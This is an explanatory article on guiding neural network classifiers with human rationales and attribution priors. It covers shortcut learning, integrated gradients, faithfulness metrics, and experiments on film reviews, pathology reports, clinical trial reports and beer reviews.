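# Guiding neural networks with human rationales and attribution priors

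## Why labels alone can teach the wrong feature, and what a rationale adds

Rationales and attribution priors are two ways of giving a neural network human knowledge about which parts of its input matter. A classification network normally learns from labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of the animal or patient records with the outcome. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) until its outputs match the labels. The labels specify the right answer but not which features of the input should produce it, so a network can get the right answers from features that its makers never meant it to use. Researchers have tried to supply this missing information since at least 2007. Some ask annotators to highlight the evidence in individual examples, while others add a term to the training objective that penalizes reliance on the wrong features.

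*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But the model was supposed to help decide whom to admit, and an asthmatic patient sent home on its prediction would not get that treatment.

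The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but nobody could see what rules they had learned. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, since it was in the data, and used logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) instead. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but a person could correct its weight by hand. The team worried less about asthma, which could be fixed, than about other patterns the networks might have learned that nobody had noticed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) retells the case to motivate training networks whose rules both generalise and agree with what experts know, though it gives the predicted outcome as readmission when it was death.

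Asthma is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. An intended feature is a property of the input that the designers want the model to base its prediction on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with small images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A classifier could separate them by shape, location, or number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules fit both the training images and new images from the same source, so the usual test on held-out data cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data,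 for example images with the stars and moons in random places.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help much, because if cows mostly stand on grass, more photographs of cows will mostly show cows on grass. The problem has also persisted in larger models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) still start from the observation in *Where Not to Learn* that class labels leave the evidence for a prediction largely unconstrained, and *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes current vision-language models, which handle images and text together, as still prone to such spurious correlations.

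### A tie that the labels cannot break

A model with two input features is enough to show the mechanism. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose that in the training data both features always equal it, so x₁ = x₂ = y. The designers want the model to use x₁, and x₂ is a shortcut. The model computes a score and predicts +1 when the score is positive:

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

On every training example this comes to (w₁ + w₂)y. The usual loss for such a classifier, the logistic loss, is then

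$$\log(1 + e^{-ys}) = \log(1 + e^{-(w_1 + w_2)})$$

When x₁ = x₂ in every training example, the model's fit depends only on the sum of the two weights. The weight pairs (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) therefore fit the training data equally well, and adding more examples with x₁ = x₂ would not separate them.

Something other than the labels must therefore determine which weights the model learns. Most training includes weight decay, a small penalty μ(w₁² + w₂²) that keeps the weights from growing. For a fixed sum w₁ + w₂, this penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. Hastie (2020) notes in *Ridge Regularization* that the same penalty gives identical variables identical coefficients in linear regression. If the model learns the weights (2, 2) and the shortcut flips at test time, so that x₂ = −x₁, the score is 2y − 2y = 0 on every example. The score then carries no information about the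 label, even though the model has perfect training accuracy.

We now add a penalty λw₂² on the shortcut's weight alone. For a fixed sum, the best weights satisfy μw₁ = (μ + λ)w₂, so setting λ = 9μ makes w₂ a tenth of w₁. When the shortcut flips, the score is (w₁ − w₂)y, which has the same sign as y, so every prediction is right again. Any positive λ would be enough. Training accuracy stays at 100% because w₁ + w₂ is still positive, but this is possible only because x₁ predicts the label perfectly on its own. If x₁ were right 80% of the time, moving the model off x₂ would lower training accuracy, and the designers would have to decide whether to accept the loss.

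The example is extreme because the two features never disagree during training. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can still favour the shortcut when the features sometimes disagree. In their linear example, the intended feature always matches the label and the shortcut matches it only nine times in ten, but the shortcut's values are ten times larger, and hundreds of further input dimensions contain pure noise. Ordinary training of a linear model tends towards the smallest weights that separate the two classes by a given margin (the score multiplied by the label). A small weight on the shortcut gives most examples the required margin, and the model can use the noise dimensions to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that with a large enough shortcut and enough noise dimensions,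 the trained model very probably depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature.

Their remedy is a different loss that pushes all examples towards the same margin and requires no human annotation. It is an alternative to rationales when the shortcut sometimes fails in training. It doesn't help with the two-feature example, because every pair of weights with the same sum already gives all examples the same margin. If a shortcut never fails in the training data, we need information from outside those data to identify it as a shortcut.

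### Rationales, masks and attributions

A rationale is the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for its label. In a favourable film review, an annotator might highlight the words "superb cast" but not the plot summary. In a free-text rationale, the annotator instead writes the reason in sentences. Software stores a highlight as a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each input feature, such as a pixel or a token (a word or piece of a word).

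Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, use masks in which 1 marks tokens inside the rationale, whereas Ross and colleagues use 1 for features that should be irrelevant. Swapping the digits in one kind of mask does not reliably produce the other, because human rationales are often incomplete. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, that annotators often mark only enough evidence to justify the label. The unmarked remainder can then include good evidence, and a method that treats all of it as irrelevant will penalise the model for using it. For this reason Chen and colleagues treat human annotations as weak and possibly incomplete guidance.

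A mask is of no use in training without some measure of what the network relies on. An attribution is a number for each input feature that estimates how much it contributed to a prediction. For a linear model this is easy: as Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, note, it is the coefficient times the feature's value. The model with weights (2, 2) and input (1, 1) gives each feature an attribution of 2. A deep network has no single coefficient per feature, and the simplest stand-in is the input gradient,

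$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

which measures how fast the output f changes when feature i changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps, pictures of which pixels matter for a given class.

Gradients are quick to compute, but they are local, which causes a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0. But the output is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0, so x is responsible for it. Networks contain many units with similar flat regions. During training, a penalty on the plain gradient would be zero at x = 2 even if x were the shortcut that the designers wanted to remove.

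Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients instead. The method starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For min(x, 1) with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0) because the attributions always add up to the difference between the function's values at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

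In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), for instance, uses 50 steps from an all-zero baseline. For text, the path runs through the words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network), and the program combines the results for each word into one score per word. Fifty steps require fifty gradient computations per input, which is tolerable for inspecting a finished model but slow inside a training loop. The choice of baseline is also somewhat arbitrary. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels can never receive any attribution, because x_i − x′_i is zero for them. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, address both problems with expected gradients, a variant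 that samples its baselines from the training data.

Attention weights and occlusion are two other kinds of attribution that come up often. Many language networks compute attention weights, which set how much each token's representation feeds into the next step. People read these weights as importance scores, although each representation already mixes in information from other tokens. Occlusion removes or masks a feature and takes the resulting change in the output as that feature's attribution.

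### Putting the knowledge into the loss

With a measure of reliance in hand, the penalty from the two-feature example extends to any differentiable network. The general objective, in the notation of Erion and colleagues, is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\, \Omega(\Phi(\theta, X))$$

Here θ is the network's weights, and 𝓛 is the task loss on inputs X with labels y. Φ contains the attributions for the training inputs, and Ω is a penalty that grows as those attributions depart from what people believe about the task. The penalty strength λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. Erion and colleagues call the added term an attribution prior. When its target is a human rationale, it is often called explanation regularisation. The guided attribution method is the one that produces Φ during training, and it may differ from the methods researchers use afterwards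 to check the result.

Ω can be simple. Liu and Avci sum the squared differences between each token's attribution and a target value. Ross and colleagues square the input gradient for each feature the mask marks as irrelevant. The two-feature example did the same, since the gradient of its score with respect to x₂ is w₂.

The penalty λΩ is called a prior because adding it to the loss has the same effect as placing a prior on the weights. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labels given the weights, so minimising the loss maximises that probability. Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by a prior, which expresses how plausible the weights were before anyone saw the labels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so adding λΩ to the loss is equivalent to multiplying by a prior proportional to e^(−λΩ), which makes networks with implausible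 attributions improbable. Hastie gives the classic case, in which a squared penalty on coefficients corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero. In the two-feature example, if the loss is a sum over the examples, λw₂² corresponds to a normal prior on w₂ with variance 1/(2λ), so a larger λ expresses a firmer belief that the shortcut should not count. This interpretation is not quite exact for deep networks, since Φ depends on the training inputs as well as the weights, and in practice people usually choose λ by trying several values.

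Deleting a misleading feature is often reasonable when it is a column in a table, such as asthma. Deletion works less well when a feature matters in only some examples or when the mask contains mistakes, so Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty. A penalty also needs masks only during training, while deletion requires identifying what to remove from every new input.

Neither approach fully repairs the pneumonia model, however. Driving the asthma attribution to zero stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but asthmatics with pneumonia are at higher risk if they stay out of hospital. Caruana and colleagues mention either setting the negative asthma weight to zero or making it positive. A mask of zeros and ones can express only the correction to zero, because making the weight positive requires a target with a sign.

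### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution prior acts on a network's attributions, but its designers care about the network's behaviour, which the attributions may not reflect. Plausibility is how well a model's attributions agree with human rationales, while faithfulness is how well they reflect what the model's prediction depends on.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. But the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility. They also argue for treating faithfulness as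 a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere.

This matters for attribution priors because training against human rationales raises plausibility more or less by construction. A model can satisfy the penalty by dropping the shortcut, or by changing its attributions while still using the shortcut, as is possible on the flat part of min(x, 1), where the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat overlap between attributions and annotations as proof of what a model causally relies on.

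Two common checks on faithfulness work by erasing parts of the input. Write m(x) for the model's confidence in a class given the full input x, r for the rationale alone, and x∖r for the input without the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

A sufficiency near zero means the rationale is enough to support the prediction, so low values are good despite the name. High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed. The rationale in these formulas can be a person's highlight or the features with the highest attributions.

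Suppose x₁ is the rationale in the two-feature model, the input is (1, 1), and erasing a feature sets it to 0. The logistic function turns scores of 4, 2 and 0 into confidences of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. With weights (2, 2), keeping only x₁ and removing only x₁ both leave a score of 2, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 0.10. With weights (4, 0), keeping only x₁ leaves a score of 4 and removing it leaves 0, so sufficiency is 0 and comprehensiveness is 0.48. The two models have the same confidence on every training example, but the erasure test distinguishes them without any data in which the shortcut flips.

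Setting a feature to zero is harmless in a linear model, but deep networks are less predictable on inputs unlike their training data. Kamp and colleagues point out that deleting words often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences. Some of the change in the model's confidence may then come from the odd wording that remains rather than from the loss of the deleted words.

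## Film reviews and pathology reports: is a highlight worth more than another label?

Erasing a rationale can help train a model as well as check one. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight phrases in film reviews, then trained a classifier to give a less confident answer when one of those phrases was missing. They were concerned more with the expense of labelling than with shortcuts, and hypothesised that an annotator's time is sometimes better spent explaining labels than producing more of them.

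### From a highlight to a training example

Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes. The version they used is linear. It represents a review as a vector x with one entry per word, gives each word a weight, and predicts "positive" when the weighted sum w·x is above zero. Training looks for the smallest weights that classify the training reviews correctly with some room to spare. With labels y of +1 or −1, the requirement for review i is

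$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i$$

where the slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 allows a difficult review to miss the requirement at a price.

Suppose the annotator has highlighted several phrases in this review. Deleting phrase j gives a contrast example vᵢⱼ, which is the same review with one piece of evidence gone. It may still be a positive review overall, so the method doesn't require the prediction to change. It requires only that the original score higher than the contrast example by a margin µ (or lower, if the review is negative):

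$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu(1 - \xi_{ij})$$

Because the score is linear, the difference between the two scores is the score of the difference between the two vectors. Dividing by µ then gives

$$y_i\; w \cdot \frac{x_i - v_{ij}}{\mu} \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}$$

which has the same form as the requirement for an ordinary review. The vector (xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/µ can therefore join the training set as a pseudo-example with the label yᵢ, and existing SVM software needs almost no changes. The full objective is to minimise

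$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}}\sum_{i,j} \xi_{ij}$$

C_contrast does the job of the penalty strength λ, since it sets how much a violated highlight costs.

In a made-up positive review, "Friday: superb cast, laughed throughout", the annotator has highlighted "superb cast" and "laughed throughout". An ordinary SVM trained on this review alone would give each of the five words a weight of 0.2, the smallest weights that reach a score of 1, so "Friday" would get as much credit as "superb". Deleting "superb cast" would lower the score by 0.4.

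If µ is 0.5, the first pseudo-example has a 2 for "superb", a 2 for "cast" and zeros elsewhere, so its score under the old weights is 0.8, which is too low. The smallest weights that satisfy all three requirements are 0.25 for each highlighted word and 0 for "Friday", and the review still scores exactly 1 with them.

Neither pseudo-example contains "Friday", so nothing penalises the word directly. Its weight falls to zero because the highlighted phrases already supply the whole score and SVM training keeps weights small. In a larger collection, the word could keep some weight if it helped classify other reviews. Incomplete highlights therefore do less harm than they would under a penalty on everything the annotator left unmarked. In effect, the method sets a minimum comprehensiveness for each highlighted phrase, measured in score instead of confidence.

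### What the highlights were worth

The data were 2,000 film reviews from the internet, half positive and half negative, all with clearly high or low ratings. One of the three researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 of them, an average of 8.55 per review, and the remaining 200 were the test set. The largest training sets had 1,600 reviews, and each reported accuracy is an average over nine overlapping training sets. The classifier's only features were the presence or absence of 17,744 words and punctuation marks in each review.

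With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, or about seven fewer errors on the 200 test reviews. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. With 800 training reviews, accuracy was 86.9% without highlights, 89.2% with half of the reviews highlighted and 89.3% with all of them highlighted. Keeping a random share of the highlighted phrases in every review worked about as well as keeping all the highlighted phrases in the same share of reviews. So it may be enough for annotators to mark a few phrases in each review, which is probably faster than marking them all.

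An SVM trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the full reviews, and worse even than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. The unmarked text evidently contained a lot of usable evidence.

To measure how much time highlighting adds, Zaidan and colleagues had four annotators label some reviews, highlight others whose label they already knew, and do both on a third set. Adjusted for length, doing both took three of the annotators roughly twice as long as labelling alone (1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 times) and took the fourth 4.5 times as long. All four were faster doing the two jobs together than separately, presumably because choosing a label already requires reading the review and finding some evidence.

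Each pair of annotators gave the same label to 92% to 97% of reviews, but agreed less on highlights. Even when any overlap counted as a match, between 40% and 80% of one annotator's phrases matched another's, depending on the pair. Much of the disagreement reflects thoroughness, since one annotator marked about five phrases per review and another more than eleven. Between 76% and 91% of each annotator's phrases overlapped with a phrase from at least one of the other three. Annotators used a few phrases as evidence for opposite labels. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive review, and another marked part of it as evidence for a negative one.

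These figures allow a rough test of the hypothesis about time. If highlighting doubles the work, 800 fully highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 that are only labelled. The highlighted set gives 89.3% accuracy and the labelled set 88.5%. Highlighting half of the 800 takes about as long as labelling 1,200 and gives 89.2%. Highlighting does better, but 0.8 percentage points is less than two reviews in a test set of 200. Zaidan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that more highlights help significantly more than more documents. For the annotator who took 4.5 times as long, labelling more reviews might well have been a better use of the time.

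### A model of the annotator

Contrast examples need a neutral way to remove evidence. Deleting a word from a review is fairly neutral because most reviews lack most words anyway, but images have no equivalent operation. If an annotator marks the crossing in a handwritten "8" as what distinguishes it from a "0", painting the crossing white or black creates new shapes that may affect the classifier's output.

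Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore dropped the contrast examples and treated the highlights as data for the model to predict. Their method has two parts. A classifier with word weights θ predicts the label y from the review x, and a second model with parameters φ predicts the highlights r. Leaving out the terms that keep the parameters small, training maximises

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + C \sum_i \log p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

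The second term depends on θ because people presumably highlight the words that support the label. If an annotator keeps highlighting "succeeds" in positive reviews while the classifier gives it no weight, those highlights have low probability, and raising the word's weight makes them more probable. In the trained model, a weight of 0.13 on "succeeds" multiplied the odds of a highlight by seven compared with a word of zero weight. Other parts of φ describe the annotator's habits, such as the length of highlighted phrases and whether they stop at punctuation. These let the model explain a highlight on an uninformative word in the middle of a phrase by the habit of marking whole phrases, without having to treat every unmarked word as irrelevant.

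Zaidan and Eisner let the second model use content words only through their weights in θ. Otherwise, it could have learned directly that people tend to highlight "great", which would have predicted the highlights better without changing the classifier. The balance between the two terms also mattered. A set of 100 reviews contains 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each either highlighted or not, so with C = 1 the highlights outweighed the labels and classification became noticeably worse. The best values of C were typically between 1/300 and 1/50.

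With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, the method raised accuracy from 70–73% to 74–77%. SVMs with contrast examples reached 72–75% on the same data. The method also outperformed contrast examples on larger training sets, though not significantly at every size. Using one annotator's habits to interpret another's highlights usually lowered accuracy, but never below that of the same classifier trained without highlights.

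### Highlights without annotators

If the benefit came from a person's judgement about each review, replacing the person with a crude program should remove most of it. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010) tested this in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, using the same film reviews and contrast method. One of their programs used OpinionFinder, an existing tool that finds positive and negative expressions, and another looked up words in a list of about 8,000 with known sentiment. Both selected only whole sentences whose sentiment matched the review's label. The control was a random quarter of the sentences in each review.

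| Source of highlights | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 88.56% |
| Random sentences | 90.00% |
| Sentiment word list | 91.39% |
| Human annotator | 91.61% |
| OpinionFinder | 91.78% |
| OpinionFinder and human together | 92.50% |

OpinionFinder's machine-made highlights helped as much as the human ones, although only 55% of what it selected matched the human highlights, and it found only 45% of them. Much of what the annotator contributed was apparently general knowledge about which words express approval, which a word list already contains. People had to compile that list, but only once. Combining the two sources gave a further significant gain, so neither covered everything in the other.

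The gain from random sentences is harder to explain. It was a significant 1.4 points, nearly half the gain from human highlights, even though the sentences were chosen without regard to where the evidence was. Subtracting the contrast example from the review leaves only the words of the deleted passage, minus any that also occur elsewhere in the review, so each pseudo-example is in effect a short extra document with the review's label. Training on many of these documents probably makes the SVM spread its weight over more words, whether or not a person chose the passages, which could explain the gain. An experiment that compares human highlights only with no highlights would wrongly credit this effect to the annotator's choices.

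On product reviews, random sentences did about as well as the more careful selections. For book reviews, for instance, accuracy was 80.2% with no highlights, 81.7% with OpinionFinder, 82.1% with random sentences and 82.8% with the word list. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect this is because product reviews are short and focused. About 78% of their sentences express an opinion, compared with 25% in the film reviews, so a random sentence is usually a reasonable choice.

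Word lists also do well with neural networks. *ER-Test* (2022), a study of explanation regularisation, trained a network on short film reviews so that its attributions would match human highlights, then tested it on other kinds of review. Accuracy on restaurant reviews was 92.1% with ordinary training, 94.6% with human highlights and 94.1% with highlights from sentiment word lists. The lists did less well on tests of specific language skills, where knowing which words are positive is of limited help if the difficulty lies in how a sentence combines them. All but one of the networks trained with the lists failed these tests more often on average than the ordinary network.

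### Cancer reports and the missing control

None of the film-review experiments had one group of annotators label more documents while another group highlighted text. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this comparison, at a much larger scale. The task was to read a pathology report and name the primary cancer site, where the cancer began, from 69 possibilities. The reports came from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah.

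The rationales were a by-product of quality control. Software had already coded the reports, and specialists reviewed about a tenth of its output. When a specialist disagreed with the site the software had assigned, they entered the right one and highlighted the text that supported it. This produced 87,252 training reports with 96,679 rationales. Rationales averaged 14 words, and reports about 594.

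Metzner and colleagues trained the Clinical Longformer, a language model pretrained on medical text, and a version of it with an additional attention mechanism for words and phrases. They added each rationale to the training set as a separate short document with the report's label. For comparison, they trained both networks with 96,679 additional labelled reports instead of the rationales. The networks received no highlights with the 22,012 test reports. The results use macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives rare cancers the same weight as common ones.

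| Training data | Basic network: accuracy | Basic network: macro F1 | With phrase attention: accuracy | With phrase attention: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| Reports and all rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| Reports and additional reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

The additional reports improved performance more than the rationales did on every measure. The margin was large for the basic network, where the rationales made no significant difference. It was small for the better network, whose macro F1 rose by 0.020 with rationales and by 0.028 with more reports.

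Filtering the rationales did not change the outcome. Metzner and colleagues discarded rationales that did not support the network's prediction on their own, using a measure called sufficiency that other researchers have made a training objective. A lenient filter raised macro F1 slightly, to 0.586 and 0.620 for the two networks, but a stricter filter did worse than the lenient one on both. Adding only 100 to 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancers mostly lowered overall performance slightly.

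Another of their experiments helps to explain why the rationales added so little. The basic network reached 80.1% accuracy when trained on rationales alone and 88.1% when trained on reports with the rationales removed, almost the same as the 88.5% for complete reports. Removing the highlighted phrases from the film reviews, by contrast, had clearly hurt performance. Pathology reports seem to contain enough other evidence about the site that a network can learn the task without the sentence a specialist would highlight. Some of that evidence may be spurious, as Metzner and colleagues note, but it works on test reports from the same registries.

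The study is weaker evidence against the 2007 method than it may appear, because the two methods use highlights differently. In a linear SVM, a word has the same weight in a fragment as in the full review, so learning from the fragment necessarily changes how the SVM reads the review. A deep network has no such constraint. It can learn to classify 14-word fragments correctly and still handle 594-word reports as before. Metzner and colleagues did try two methods that used the rationales as masks inside the network, and in preliminary runs both did worse than adding them as separate documents. They did not report trying contrast examples or a penalty on attributions. (Other neural classifiers use highlights to weight or select sentences.)

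The control also matches the number of additions but not the time spent on them. A specialist has to read several hundred words to label a new report, but might need only seconds to add a highlight to one they have just read. The study gives no timings. The new reports may have had another advantage. The original training reports were ones that the coding software had got wrong, whereas most of the test reports were a random sample from the registries. If the additional reports were also ordinary ones, they made the training set more like the test set, which rationales on the old reports could not do.

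### Spending an expert's hour

*ER-Test* includes the comparison by annotation time that the pathology study lacks. Crowd workers took on average 141 seconds to label a short film review, 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they were given, and 263 seconds to do both. The researchers used these timings to calculate how many new reviews workers could annotate within different time budgets, to add to 1,000 labelled reviews. In 48 hours, workers could label 1,229 new reviews, or both label and highlight 657. Adding labels alone took at least 24 hours of work to improve accuracy noticeably. Adding reviews with both showed a similar pattern but tended to improve accuracy more at the larger time budgets, despite providing only about half as many reviews. Unlike the 2007 annotators, the workers saved no time by doing both jobs at once, perhaps because short reviews take so little time to read.

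The 2007 hypothesis holds only in some conditions. More labels are the better choice when unlabelled documents are plentiful and accuracy is still rising as labels are added. The cancer registries had about 1.6 million reports, and Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more of them if accuracy is the goal. Highlights look better when documents are scarce, as with a rare disease, or when the learning curve has flattened. They also take little extra effort if an expert has to read a long document anyway, and Metzner and colleagues agree with the 2007 paper that collecting the label and the highlight together gives the most benefit for the effort. When a word list already contains the relevant knowledge, the expert should probably do something other than highlighting.

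All of this assumes that more labels can teach the model what it is missing. If a shortcut matches the label in every available document, as in the two-feature example, more labels cannot do this, but a highlight might. The film-review and pathology experiments could not detect this benefit, because their test documents came largely from the same sources as their training documents. In *ER-Test*, human highlights left accuracy on the original kind of film review almost unchanged, at 94.1% against 94.2% for ordinary training, but raised accuracy on restaurant reviews by 2.5 points.

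## Beer reviews: classifiers that choose their evidence before they predict

Researchers have also built rationales into the network itself, rather than adding them to the training data as in the pathology study. Every prediction then depends on an estimate of which parts of the document matter. Some networks give the likely evidence more weight. Others pass only a selected passage to the classifier, and many papers treat this as a guarantee that the passage explains the prediction.

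### Weighting the likely evidence

*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) introduced a weighting design, mainly for assessing the risk of bias in clinical trials. To judge this risk, medical reviewers read a trial's report and check, for instance, whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. They also record the sentences that support each judgement. A report has about 300 sentences and, on average, less than one recorded rationale per judgement.

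The model is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text to detect short phrases. It turns each sentence j of document i into a vector x_ij. In the first stage of training, a sentence classifier learns from the human highlights to estimate the probability that a sentence is a rationale for the positive label (p_pos), a rationale for the negative label (p_neg), or neutral. In the second stage, the network adds up the sentence vectors, weighting each by the larger of the two rationale probabilities:

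$$x_i = \sum_j x_{ij} \cdot \max(p^{ij}_{\text{pos}},\, p^{ij}_{\text{neg}})$$

A final layer predicts the document's label from this sum. New documents need no highlights, because the network estimates the probabilities itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested the network on four risk-of-bias questions and on the film reviews from the 2007 work. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Random assignment | Concealed assignment | Blinded patients and staff | Blinded assessors | Film reviews |
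|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sentence weights | 72.6 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 63.6 | 87.1 |
| Weights learned from labels only | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 63.3 | 86.7 |
| SVM with contrast examples | 72.5 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 88.9 |
| Weights learned from highlights | 77.4 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 |

The most useful comparison is with the second row, a network that uses attention to weight sentences but learns the weights from document labels alone. Highlights add 2.2 to 6.3 points to its accuracy. The comparison with contrast examples is less clear on film reviews, because Zhang and colleagues' SVM scored 88.9%, whereas Zaidan and colleagues had reported 92.2% on a different set of test reviews.

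Zhang and colleagues also argue that the sentences with the highest weights are, by construction, the ones that influenced the prediction most. This doesn't quite follow, because the sum includes every sentence. If 300 neutral sentences each have a weight of 0.02, their weights add up to 6, compared with perhaps 0.9 for one clear rationale. The neutral vectors may largely cancel out, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

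Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to judge these explanations in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* They trained the highlight-based network and the attention network on the film reviews, then took the three sentences each weighted most heavily. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, one with each network's sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the predicted label. The workers preferred the highlight-based network for 43% of the 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly, the attention network for 20%, and neither for 36%. They preferred the attention network's sentences to randomly chosen ones by 57% to 16%, but the attention network's sentences were often about the plot.

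This is a test of plausibility, because the workers could not tell which sentences had determined the prediction. A more worrying result is that, on reviews both networks got wrong, the highlight-based network tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the attention network more often picked sentences that supported the right one. Strout and colleagues had too few such reviews to be sure of the pattern. If it holds, training on highlights makes a network's mistakes more convincing, so a user who checks the sentences it picked is less likely to notice them.

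### Selecting first and predicting second

A stricter design removes the low-weight text entirely. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. The selector (called the generator in the paper) reads the whole review and assigns each word a probability of being selected. The predictor (called the encoder) predicts the rating from the selected words alone. Researchers usually call the selected text a rationale, even though no person marked it.

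Let z be a mask with z_t = 1 if the selector picks word t, and let ŷ(z, x) be the rating that the predictor gives from the selected words. The cost of a selection is

$$\text{cost}(z, x, y) = \lVert \hat{y}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes each selected word, which keeps selections short, and the third penalizes each switch between selected and unselected text, which favours phrases over scattered words. In a six-word review, the masks 011100 and 101010 both select three words, but the first has two switches and the second has five. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the second and third terms add up to 7λ₁ for the first mask and 13λ₁ for the second.

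Training the selector is difficult because a word is either in or out, and a choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient. Lei and colleagues therefore minimise the average cost over the selections that the selector might make. A review of 145 words, the average length, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to add up, but the gradient of the average has a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{cost} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

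Here θ is the selector's weights. The program samples a few selections, computes the loss for each, and shifts probability toward selections with lower loss. This is REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, and its gradient estimates are noisy. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced it with a form of selection that ordinary gradients can pass through, and got slightly higher precision on the beer reviews. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses the two-network design, but trains it with another differentiable approximation and adds distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

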